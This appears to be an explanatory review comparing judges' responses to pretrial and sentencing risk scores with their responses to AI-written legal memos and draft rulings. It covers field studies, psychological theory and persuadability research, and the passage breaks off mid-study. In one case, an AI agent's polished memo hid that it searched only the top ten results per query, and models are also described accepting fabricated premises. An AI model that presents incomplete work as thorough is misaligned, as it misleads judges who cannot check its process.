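# From Risk Scores to Written AI Reasoning: What the Evidence Says About Judges

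## What a risk score and a written legal analysis each give a judge

Courts in the United States have given judges risk scores for years. These are numbers or categories that estimate, from a few recorded facts, how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. Judges now also receive legal analysis from language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and write prose in response to a prompt. The analysis may summarise a motion, set out the law with citations and propose a ruling. Researchers have observed judges using risk scores in real courtrooms, but evidence on machine-written analysis has only begun to appear, so people may try to predict how judges will respond to the analysis from how they respond to the scores. This is an example of transfer, which means using a finding from one kind of advice, task or population to predict what happens with another.

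The prediction matters because judges already use AI. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22% used AI weekly or daily.

### The score on the page

Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding on what conditions an arrested person may go home before trial. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research for courts that use the tool, lists nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any charge pending at the time, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Four of these are used to predict failure to appear, seven to predict a new arrest, and five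 to predict a new violent arrest. Each factor carries points. A conversion table turns the totals for the first two predictions into scores from 1 to 6, where lower is better, and the third prediction is given as a yes-or-no flag.

The judge has to spend time on little of this, as a sample form shows. *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026), from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, presents a fictitious 41-year-old arrested for trespass and a first theft. The form gives a score of 2 for failure to appear, a 3 for new criminal activity and no violence flag. Below the scores it lists the answers to the factor questions, so a reader can check the arithmetic. For the new criminal activity score, a prior misdemeanour conviction adds one point and a prior sentence to incarceration adds two. Three or four points convert to a score of 3, according to the table in *Public Safety Assessment*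 (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. A note at the bottom of the form gives a 90% likelihood of appearing in court, a 75% likelihood of staying free of arrest and a 96% likelihood of staying free of arrest for violence.

The Montana form also has a line for presumptive release conditions, here the lowest level of pretrial monitoring. That line is a recommendation, and it does not come from the score itself. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* (2022) explains that the PSA yields a score, and each jurisdiction writes a separate grid that matches scores to levels of release. It says the grid should never include detention and should also exclude financial conditions. Not every court follows that advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how Dane County, Wisconsin, uses a fixed formula to combine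 the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. The formula recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. A study of "the PSA" in one county therefore evaluates both the score and a local policy.

COMPAS, a commercial tool, often reaches the judge later, in the report that a corrections department prepares before sentencing. Bradley (2016), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, described its risk section as a bar chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale of one to ten. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) defines scores on its failure-to-appear scale as low from 1 to 4, medium from 5 to 7 and high from 8 to 10. The scores rank a defendant relative to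 a comparison group, and an expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing court did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin. A COMPAS report also covers needs such as housing or treatment for substance abuse, which Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) treats separately from the prediction of new offences. The bar chart comes with no proposed sentence, and the report in Loomis's case included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison.

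### The memo and the draft ruling

A language model can give a judge the sort of document a law clerk would write. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* describes pilots of a tool from the company Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use it to do legal research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which a judge may adopt, change or discard. In Riverside County, court attorneys use it mainly for research memos and do not draft tentative rulings with it. A memo contains a legal question, the relevant authorities and an argument that applies them to the facts. A draft ruling adds the outcome, in wording the judge could copy into the court's order. Both are written reasoning, meaning a language model's legal analysis in prose, usually with a proposed answer.

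Ho and Martin used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as an agent that could search and download by itself. They asked it whether members of the public had objected on certain legal grounds to a federal council's decision to rescind its environmental-review regulations, and whether the council had answered them adequately. In 18 minutes the agent located a docket of 88,800 comments, worked through more than 500,000 words of them, extracted supporting quotations and wrote a structured memorandum with precise citations. Ho and Martin thought the memorandum was a strikingly useful starting point. When they inspected the agent's steps, however, they saw that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it may have missed many relevant comments. A judge with only the finished memorandum would have had little chance of noticing this.

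A written analysis can be fluent, meaning smooth, confident and well organised, whether or not its content is sound. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), examiners marked AI-written rulings from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 got the best mark, 37 out of 100, for a draft that resembled a real ruling but dealt with a problem the case did not contain. "It looks legitimate until you read it carefully," the judges noted. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. A risk score has no prose to make it seem sound, and a score of 3 looks the same whether or not the defendant will be arrested again.

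### Three questions about AI advice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, sort the research on risk assessment by whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether it changes the judge's decision. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A tool can predict better than chance and still do worse than judges. It can also outperform judges in a direct comparison but fail to improve their decisions when they receive it as advice. Even an excellent recommendation has no effect if judges routinely disregard it.

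A judge and a risk tool work from different information. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool computes a prediction f(X) from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is information the tool never receives, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A judge who overrides the tool because of U may be correcting an error, but one who does so because of ε is probably making the decision worse. An outside observer may not be able to tell which has happened.

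Standalone accuracy is how often the AI is right when no person is involved. It covers both how well the tool predicts and whether it beats the judge. The evidence on how well risk scores predict is respectable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six pretrial instruments with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. Comparisons with judges are mixed. In one simulation, release decisions by a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, but in Dane County the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the judge did.

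*Judge AI* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for written reasoning. It had a language model decide experimental cases that human judges had already decided, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. No judge in that experiment read the model's analysis before ruling.

Decisions that people make after seeing AI advice need to be studied directly, and a judge's recollection is poor evidence of how the advice affected them. The trial judge in Loomis's case cited the COMPAS result among the reasons for ruling out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without it. Nobody can check that claim from a single case. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone, using a trial that randomly decided which cases came to the judge with a PSA report. Field studies of risk scores have so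 far found modest effects on decisions at most. No similar trial has been announced for the Los Angeles pilot. A court spokesperson told CalMatters, the news organisation that first published the story, that the standards for drafts include accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A draft could meet all of these standards without improving the judge's ruling.

### From the AI's accuracy to the judge's

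Simple arithmetic connects standalone accuracy to the aided decision. Suppose a case has one right answer. Either the AI's advice is correct and the judge must accept it, or the advice is wrong and the judge must reject it in favour of the right answer. The share of wrong answers that the judge puts right in this way is error recovery. Adding the two routes to a right decision gives:

aided accuracy = (AI accuracy × agreement with correct advice) + (AI error rate × error recovery)

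If a judge always follows the AI, agreement with correct advice is 100% and error recovery is zero, so aided accuracy equals the AI's own accuracy. If a judge ignores the AI and decides correctly 70% of the time whether or not its advice is correct, then agreement with correct advice, error recovery and aided accuracy are all 70%.

Most judges will fall somewhere in between, and for them an explanation can raise one rate and lower the other. An explanation here is any material shown with an AI answer that gives grounds for it. In an invented example where each case has two possible outcomes, judges shown a bare answer accept 85% of the AI's correct advice and recover from 30% of its errors. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the correct advice but recover from only 10% of the errors. The table also gives reliance, which is how often the final decision matches the AI's advice, right or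 wrong.

| AI accuracy | What the judge sees | Aided accuracy | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Answer only | 74% | 82% |
| 80% | Answer with explanation | 78% | 94% |
| 60% | Answer only | 63% | 79% |
| 60% | Answer with explanation | 61% | 93% |

With the more accurate AI, judges who see the explanation gain eight correct decisions per hundred cases and lose four. With the less accurate AI, they gain six and lose eight. In this example, the explanation breaks even when the AI is right two times in three. Reliance rises steeply in both halves of the table, so measuring only how often judges followed the advice would not show whether the explanation helped or harmed their decisions. The two cases differ in overreliance, which means following wrong advice.

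The example holds agreement and recovery fixed while the AI's accuracy changes, but in practice they may well change with it. A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain could be harder to spot. Also, when there are more than two possible outcomes, a judge who rejects a memo's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

### What transfer would require

Findings about risk scores would carry over to written reasoning if the task, judges' responses to the advice, the AI's errors, and the measure of whether a decision was right were all similar.

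Risk scores and written analyses differ most in how much of the judge's work they cover. After reading a PSA form, the judge still has to hear the lawyers, apply the law on release and choose conditions. A draft ruling already covers the record, the authorities, the argument and the result. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously to CalMatters, feared that courts would take a machine's tentative decision as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The difference is sometimes smaller. Dane County's score comes with a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, so it is fairly similar to a short memo that proposes one or the other, while a COMPAS bar alone is very different from a memo on the meaning of a statute.

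If judges respond similarly to risk scores and written analyses, the rates of agreement and recovery measured with scores also hold for written analyses. There are reasons to doubt this. A judge can set aside a risk score of 3 without rebutting anything, because the score comes with no argument. To set aside a written analysis, the judge has to find the step that fails, which takes effort and might lower the recovery rate. But the analysis also contains steps and citations the judge can check, which might raise it.

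The PSA's errors are statistical. If 75% of people with a certain score stay free of arrest, about a quarter do not, and the form does not show which ones. Only outside information can help the judge identify them. The same nine answers always produce the same score. A language model can cite a provision that does not exist, which a judge can catch by looking it up. It can also leave out an objection that its search never reached, which is far harder to catch. Its errors depend on what the user typed, too. When Ho and Martin asked a model a question containing a fabricated holding, the model accepted the premise and reasoned from it. A recovery rate from studies of scores does not describe any of these language model errors.

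Even with risk scores, it is hard to measure whether a decision was right. A missed court date is easy to identify, but courts observe it only for people they release. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The random assignment in Dane County let Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the difference in error rates between judges with and without the PSA, but not either rate by itself. A legal analysis may have no later event to check it against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focused on risk assessment partly because the legal correctness of an opinion is so hard to measure. *Judge AI* scored decisions by their fidelity to precedent, and the model did better than the judges on that standard. The model also closely resembled a group of students, and the authors remark that few people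 would think those students qualified to be judges. If the judges had good reasons for departing from precedent, the same standard would still count their decisions as errors, and a judge who rejected the model's advice for those reasons would lower aided accuracy in the formula.

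## Field studies of judges who receive risk scores

States that introduce risk scores in court usually hope to detain fewer low-risk people. Judges can disagree with the score, so the outcome depends on how they use it. Researchers have studied how judges use the scores in a few American jurisdictions, mostly by comparing decisions before and after a reform, and in one county with a randomised trial.

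### Reforms in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky passed House Bill 463, which required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail. It recommended release without money bail for anyone whose risk was low or moderate. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied what followed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016.

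The law raised the overall release rate by less than 13 points. A 2018 brief by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society puts the increase at four points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the recommendations, the rate would have risen by 37 points. The actual increase was probably smaller than 13 points partly because some defendants who no longer had to post bail would have found the money anyway.

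Judges in Virginia receive the score at sentencing. The state's tool, introduced in 2003, recommends punishments other than jail or prison (diversion) for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found little or no effect on incarceration there either. They also found that some judges followed the tool far more closely than others.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise Stevenson and Doleac's later work on Virginia, which looked at who benefits when judges depart from the tool's recommendation. Age, marital status and employment all predicted departures towards leniency. Race also predicted departures, with longer sentences for Black offenders, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read as a possible sign of bias. The tool's influence on sentences shrank over time. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always accepted its advice on diversion. In the simulation, sentences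 were shorter and incarceration fell, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

A common weakness of these comparisons is that other things change at the same time as judges start receiving scores. Random assignment removes that problem.

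### The randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, cases were randomly assigned to reach the judge with or without a PSA report. Kosuke Imai and co-authors published the first analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues then used a slightly updated version of the same interim data, covering 1,891 cases. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
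|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when it was a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation about three times in four with the report and 69.9% of the time without it, because judge and formula often reached the same view. Seeing the report therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), or roughly one case in eighteen. Any study that reports only how often people agree with AI advice can overstate how much they rely on it, because some would have made the same decision without the advice.

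The judge was much more willing to reject harsh advice than lenient advice. Even with the report, the judge declined to set cash bail in nearly half of the cases where the formula recommended it. The report had some effect on which defendants had to pay, but the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

The PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate either. For missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests separately, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have avoided that outcome on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who did not avoid it. None of the differences between decisions with and without the PSA was statistically significant, and the estimates were fairly precise. The judge also became no better at telling which recommendations to reject. These results are partly explained by how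 few decisions the PSA affected. If it changed only about one in eighteen, accuracy could not have shifted far in either direction.

The team also tested a language model in place of the judge. Like the PSA, the model classified defendants worse than the judge did. The test was done in 2024 and had the model predict behaviour on its own, so it has little bearing on current models or on judges who read a model's analysis.

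The trial involved only one judge, who received the report just in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this design may itself have weakened the judge's response. People like to decide similar cases in similar ways, so a judge who gets scores in half of the cases may find it simplest to ignore the scores altogether.

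Raji and Liu model a judge's responsiveness, the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view. In their models, responsiveness can rise with the share of cases that carry a score, fall as the tool flags more people as high-risk, and fall as the judge sees the tool make mistakes. In the simplest version, a judge ignores the tool until scores appear in a large enough share of cases, then always follows it. Simulations based on the Dane County data give different effects for different trial designs. Because the simulations assume that responsiveness changes in these ways, they cannot show that the Dane County judge reasoned this way. Kentucky and Virginia also provide evidence against a large hidden effect, since both states introduced their tools statewide and release and incarceration still changed little.

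### When judges override the score

Frequent overrides would improve decisions if judges rejected mainly the bad recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this in bail decisions. The courts in the study assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and differences in results reflect the judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, some of its 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

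To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use, including homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the view of a pretrial officer. Adding these details to a model of the judges' choices made its predictions more accurate for the better judges and less accurate for the worse ones. The better judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss a hearing or commit an offence.

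Some judges seem to use information the tool lacks, while others react to details that only look important. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from 62 judges, but it explains how a court can have many overrides and no overall gain in accuracy, because the good overrides and the bad ones may cancel out.

### The same score, with and without a recommendation

Kentucky judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before House Bill 463. The law added advice on how to act on that level, without changing how it was calculated. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the prediction that someone is low-risk from the recommendation to release them, which judges usually receive together.

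Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offence to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The risk level came from a checklist of yes-or-no questions about such things as missed court dates, pending cases and means of support. According to the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright is a researcher, 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers didn't tell judges the points, and until June 2011 they could leave out the level too. After that they had to include the level, and for low and moderate levels the law recommended release without a money requirement, which Albright calls lenient bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

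The recommendation for lenient bail covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32%. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The checklist could only rank defendants by risk. The legislature chose how much risk to accept and attached that choice to the score.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk cases as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Albright excluded many misdemeanours because the law also had police issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of people in jail. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases with lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. It rose at every score from 0 to 13, with no similar jump in high-risk cases.

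To better isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation of lenient bail. They were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get it. Part of that gap had other causes, since the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cutoff more often had a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, when defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of nearly 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

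Some judges may not have been using risk levels before the law made them compulsory, so part of the 6.2 points could come from those judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimated how common this was from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio implies that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

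That range depends on the assumption that judges used the levels equally often at both lines, and it is based on less than three months of data from before the law. In a separate check that uses neither line, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, so judges learned nothing new from the words "low risk". The share given lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

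An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), gave a figure of 50% for marginal cases, which the later analysis replaces with a range of 30–40%. The 2025 version also reports an increase of about half, but this is the unadjusted increase for all low- and moderate-risk cases.

These effects are large, but a 15-point rise from 31% still left more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants facing money bail against the law's recommendation. Judges also overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants. According to Albright's slides on an earlier version of the study, automatic compliance would have given lenient bail to 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants. After the law, 36.7% and 46% actually received it, a gap nearly three times as wide. Black defendants were also less likely to get lenient bail than white defendants with identical scores. Judges who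 saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and differences in judges' experience, local elections or crime rates did not appear to explain this.

Two other studies that Albright cites suggest the same thing. In one, release rates fell by 50% when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. In the other, officials made arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines, and the mistaken recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed.

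### Cover for a decision that goes wrong

Albright argues that the Kentucky recommendation affected judges' decisions by changing the consequences they would face for a mistake, rather than by giving them new information about risk. A judge who releases someone without bail can expect criticism if that person is arrested again. If the judge followed an official recommendation, some of the blame may go to whoever wrote it.

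In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected downsides of lenient bail and money bail. For lenient bail, this is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. For money bail, it is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the downside to the judge of having detained someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame is worth 10 units, so lenient bail has an expected downside of 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the person in jail, with a downside of 3 units, so its expected downside is 1.5 and the judge chooses it. If a recommendation of lenient bail then reduces the blame from 10 units to 7 while the predicted chance of misconduct stays at 20%, the expected downside of lenient bail falls to 1.4 and the judge switches to it.

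Judges and others sometimes talk as though they see it this way. Albright quotes a report that New York judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

The Kentucky data rule out the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, but they don't show that blame is the reason. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature and they thought they should. Others may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason for overriding it. Either motive would produce the same rise in lenient bail. Albright says only that the results are consistent with the blame explanation. In 2024 Albright wrote of "reputational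 cover" for judges, and in 2025 of reduced liability. Albright's summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. This pattern fits the blame explanation, because judges who wanted protection from criticism would behave this way, but so would judges who wanted to look tough before an election, whatever the algorithm advised.

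*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, suggests a more selective use of scores. It found that judges under public scrutiny cited scores to make punitive decisions look legitimate. On this account, judges often decide first and then use the score to defend the decision. Agreement between scores and decisions would then overstate the scores' influence, though for a different reason than in Dane County.

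Advice gives judges cover only if the public blames them less for following it, and survey experiments on Americans in 2021 and 2022 found no sign of this. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison. Participants rated how much the judge was to blame.

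In the first experiment, which pooled two samples totalling about 2,800 people, judges who followed the algorithm got slightly more blame than judges who decided alone, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges who rejected the algorithm's advice also got slightly more blame, by about 0.06. Neither the algorithm's advice nor a probation officer's advice significantly changed the effect of the other, and the advice did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. A second experiment with 1,423 people found smaller differences in the same direction, none of them significant. Some participants seemed to think that a judge who went along with the algorithm had failed to do the job. People who strongly trusted experts were harder on judges who rejected the advice, but they were a minority.

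These results weaken the blame explanation but don't rule it out. The experiments measured how members of the public react to a short story, while Albright's model concerns what judges expect to happen to them. A judge may expect protection from blame that the public would not give. Judges may also worry less about the average voter than about a newspaper, a prosecutor or an election opponent who could use an ignored recommendation against them. The experiments also covered only one kind of mistake, the release of someone who goes on to do harm. There is good evidence that the Kentucky recommendation changed bail decisions, but it is still unclear why.

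### How large the effects are overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research published mainly between 2010 and 2025. They concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and found that judges often override the tools. They saw no evidence that judges substitute scores for thinking, and they take the declining influence of Virginia's tool as a reason to worry less about this risk.

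Some of the evidence looks more favourable to the tools. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found lower incarceration where courts used risk assessment, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 20% of defendants would go to jail without risk assessment, about 14% would with it. Reoffending was also slightly lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and its authors rated the evidence as weak. The Dane County trial is much better protected against bias, but it covered only one judge in one county.

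Much of the apparent gap between Albright's results and a verdict of "modest" comes from how the effect is expressed. At the line between moderate and high risk, an increase of 30–40% is about five or six extra lenient decisions per hundred cases. In Dane County, seeing the PSA raised agreement by a similar 5.6 points. The 15-point rise across Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk cases is harder to call modest. It came from a recommendation in state law for much more leniency than judges had been showing, and Stevenson's figures suggest that a good part of the initial change did not last.

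A score with no proposed action, a score with a county's formula attached and a score backed by a state law are different kinds of advice, so it would be a mistake to treat their effects as a single quantity. Kentucky is the place where a researcher could separate the recommendation's effect from the prediction's, and the recommendation had a substantial effect of its own there.

### A short and familiar signal

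All of these judges received very brief risk information. Kentucky judges heard one of three words in a phone call, sometimes with a standard recommendation. The state had used pretrial scoring since 1976, so its judges were familiar with the idea by 2011. The Dane County judge received 948 PSA reports in the interim data alone, all based on the same nine factors. With that much repetition, a judge can settle on a general approach to the score, such as giving it weight only in borderline cases, instead of rethinking it each time.

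The scores also covered only part of the decision. A Virginia judge could accept that an offender was unlikely to reoffend and still choose prison because the crime was serious. An override in these studies therefore does not always mean that the judge distrusted the prediction. Overriding also took little effort. Judges in Kentucky had to say only two words to the pretrial officer.

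## Theory: why an argument may influence a judge differently from a number

A judge who hears "moderate risk" over the phone can weigh it or ignore it in seconds. A ten-page analysis gives the judge far more to react to, and studies of risk scores cannot show which parts would influence the decision. Theories of how people take advice are useful here because they predict different responses to a bare number than to a reasoned text.

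### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack demonstrated it with German legal professionals in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). In one experiment, participants read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either 3 or 9. Participants who rolled 9 chose sentences averaging about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled 3. Legal experience did not reduce the effect.

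One explanation is that asking a judge whether nine months is too long a sentence brings to mind the facts that would justify a long one. The judge then decides based on real facts of the case, but a skewed selection of them.

Anchors should influence a judge most when they are in the same units as the decision. A risk score of 3 is not a length of sentence or an amount of bail, so it should be a weak anchor, whereas a proposed sentence or damages award should be a strong one. If anchoring were the only influence, a draft award with six pages of analysis would affect the judge's decision about as much as the same figure alone.

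Many legal questions don't have a numerical answer, but a tentative conclusion may influence a judge in a similar way to a number. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which AI explanations anchored people who saw them before forming their own view. Judges who write down a provisional answer before reading the AI's analysis should therefore be less affected by it.

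### Content and surface cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain when arguments persuade people. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through. People who are motivated and able to do this respond mainly to the argument's quality, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. Others take the peripheral route and respond to cues such as the author's reputation or the length of the text.

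In a 1981 experiment, students heard a proposal for a compulsory exam before graduation. When the exam would affect them personally, strong arguments persuaded them much more than weak ones. When it would not start for ten years, the expertise of the people proposing it mattered more.

A risk score contains no argument, so a judge can respond only to cues such as the tool's reputation or the legislature's endorsement. A written analysis can persuade through its reasoning as well as through cues. A judge who has time and knows the subject well should accept sound reasoning and reject weak reasoning, but a busy judge may rely on the confident tone and the number of citations.

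Language models supply those cues reliably. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran found that 99% of GPT-4o's short rationales mentioned precedent and 76% mentioned the statute, compared with 61% and 34% for human judges. Surface cues are a reasonable guide if analyses that look better are also sounder, but the Polish exam rulings showed that a model's draft can look right and address the wrong problem. The theory predicts that fluency will mislead judges most when they are short of time or outside their field.

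### Reasons that a judge can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI is asked whether any path through a maze leads to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose solving a problem unaided takes time S, checking the AI's answer takes time C, and the AI is right with probability p. A person who checks first, and solves the problem only if the answer fails, takes C + (1 − p)S on average, which is less than S when C is less than pS. If a legal question takes ten hours to research and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking saves time only if it takes less than eight hours. This assumes that the check catches every mistake, so in practice it has to be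 even quicker.

Even a poor adviser can help someone who can reliably check its advice. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone and has an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If that person can always tell when the AI is right, their accuracy rises to 82%.

A judge can check some legal claims as easily as the path through the maze, by looking up whether a case exists or whether a statute sets a 30-day deadline. Other claims require weighing many facts, and no single passage settles them. Fok and Weld illustrate the same contrast with two examples. A trusted source that states where Einstein was born settles the question, but highlighted phrases in a film review don't settle whether the review is favourable overall.

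A judge can confirm every step of a memo that argues for one outcome and still not know whether the other side has a better argument. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but comparing the exits requires the shortest path to each. A memo that sets out the best case for each side should therefore help judges catch more errors. If the judge finds a broken step, the conclusion may still be right for some other reason, just as a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

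On this theory, risk scores should persuade judges poorly, because an arrest depends partly on events that have not happened yet, and so nothing on a PSA form can confirm that a particular person will be arrested.

### One part of the decision or all of it

An analysis that answers the whole legal question can change a judge's decision more than a risk score can, because the score informs only part of that decision.

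In the choice-of-law problem in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the judge had only to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident that badly injured a passenger. The passenger's pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped the award at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. Accepting a one-word answer from an adviser could therefore change the award by $500,000.

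The small effects in the field studies of risk scores may partly reflect this ceiling. If so, they are weak evidence of how judges would respond to a complete answer. But a complete answer also gives the judge more points to disagree with, and a judge who spots a factual mistake early on may distrust everything after it.

### Text that a judge can reuse

Judges who agree with a risk score still have to write the order themselves, but they can paste in most of a draft ruling they agree with. Suppose that reading and editing a draft takes 30 minutes and writing a new ruling takes four hours. Accepting the draft then saves the judge three and a half hours, whatever its merits. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges could override the risk score recommendation with two words.

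Adopting an AI's draft saves a judge work, and this incentive would exist even if the text had no persuasive power. A judge with mild doubts about a draft might adopt it anyway because writing a new one would take an evening. Judges may therefore follow the AI more often without being any more convinced by it, and the effect should be strongest where caseloads are heavy and the stakes look low.

Models already write text that a court could use with little editing. Posner and Saran reviewed GPT-5's opinions in the car accident case and found all of them clear, accurate and well written. One opinion opens with the governing authority, addresses the opposing precedent and ends "Nebraska law applies."

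Judges could also use some of the time saved to check the draft. A judge who spends an hour testing a draft instead of four hours writing one may reach a better decision in less time. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that software design affects how judges use a model's text. A tool could make checking easier by opening the cited passage next to each claim, or make it easier to accept the draft by adding a button that inserts it into an order.

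### Advice that the parties can influence

A defendant can change a score based on criminal history only by showing that the record is wrong. A prosecutor has a little more influence, since the PSA considers whether the charged offence is violent. But if a language model reads the parties' submissions, a better-written submission may change its answer.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far written arguments sway language models acting as judges. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acting as advocates wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model configurations then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates.

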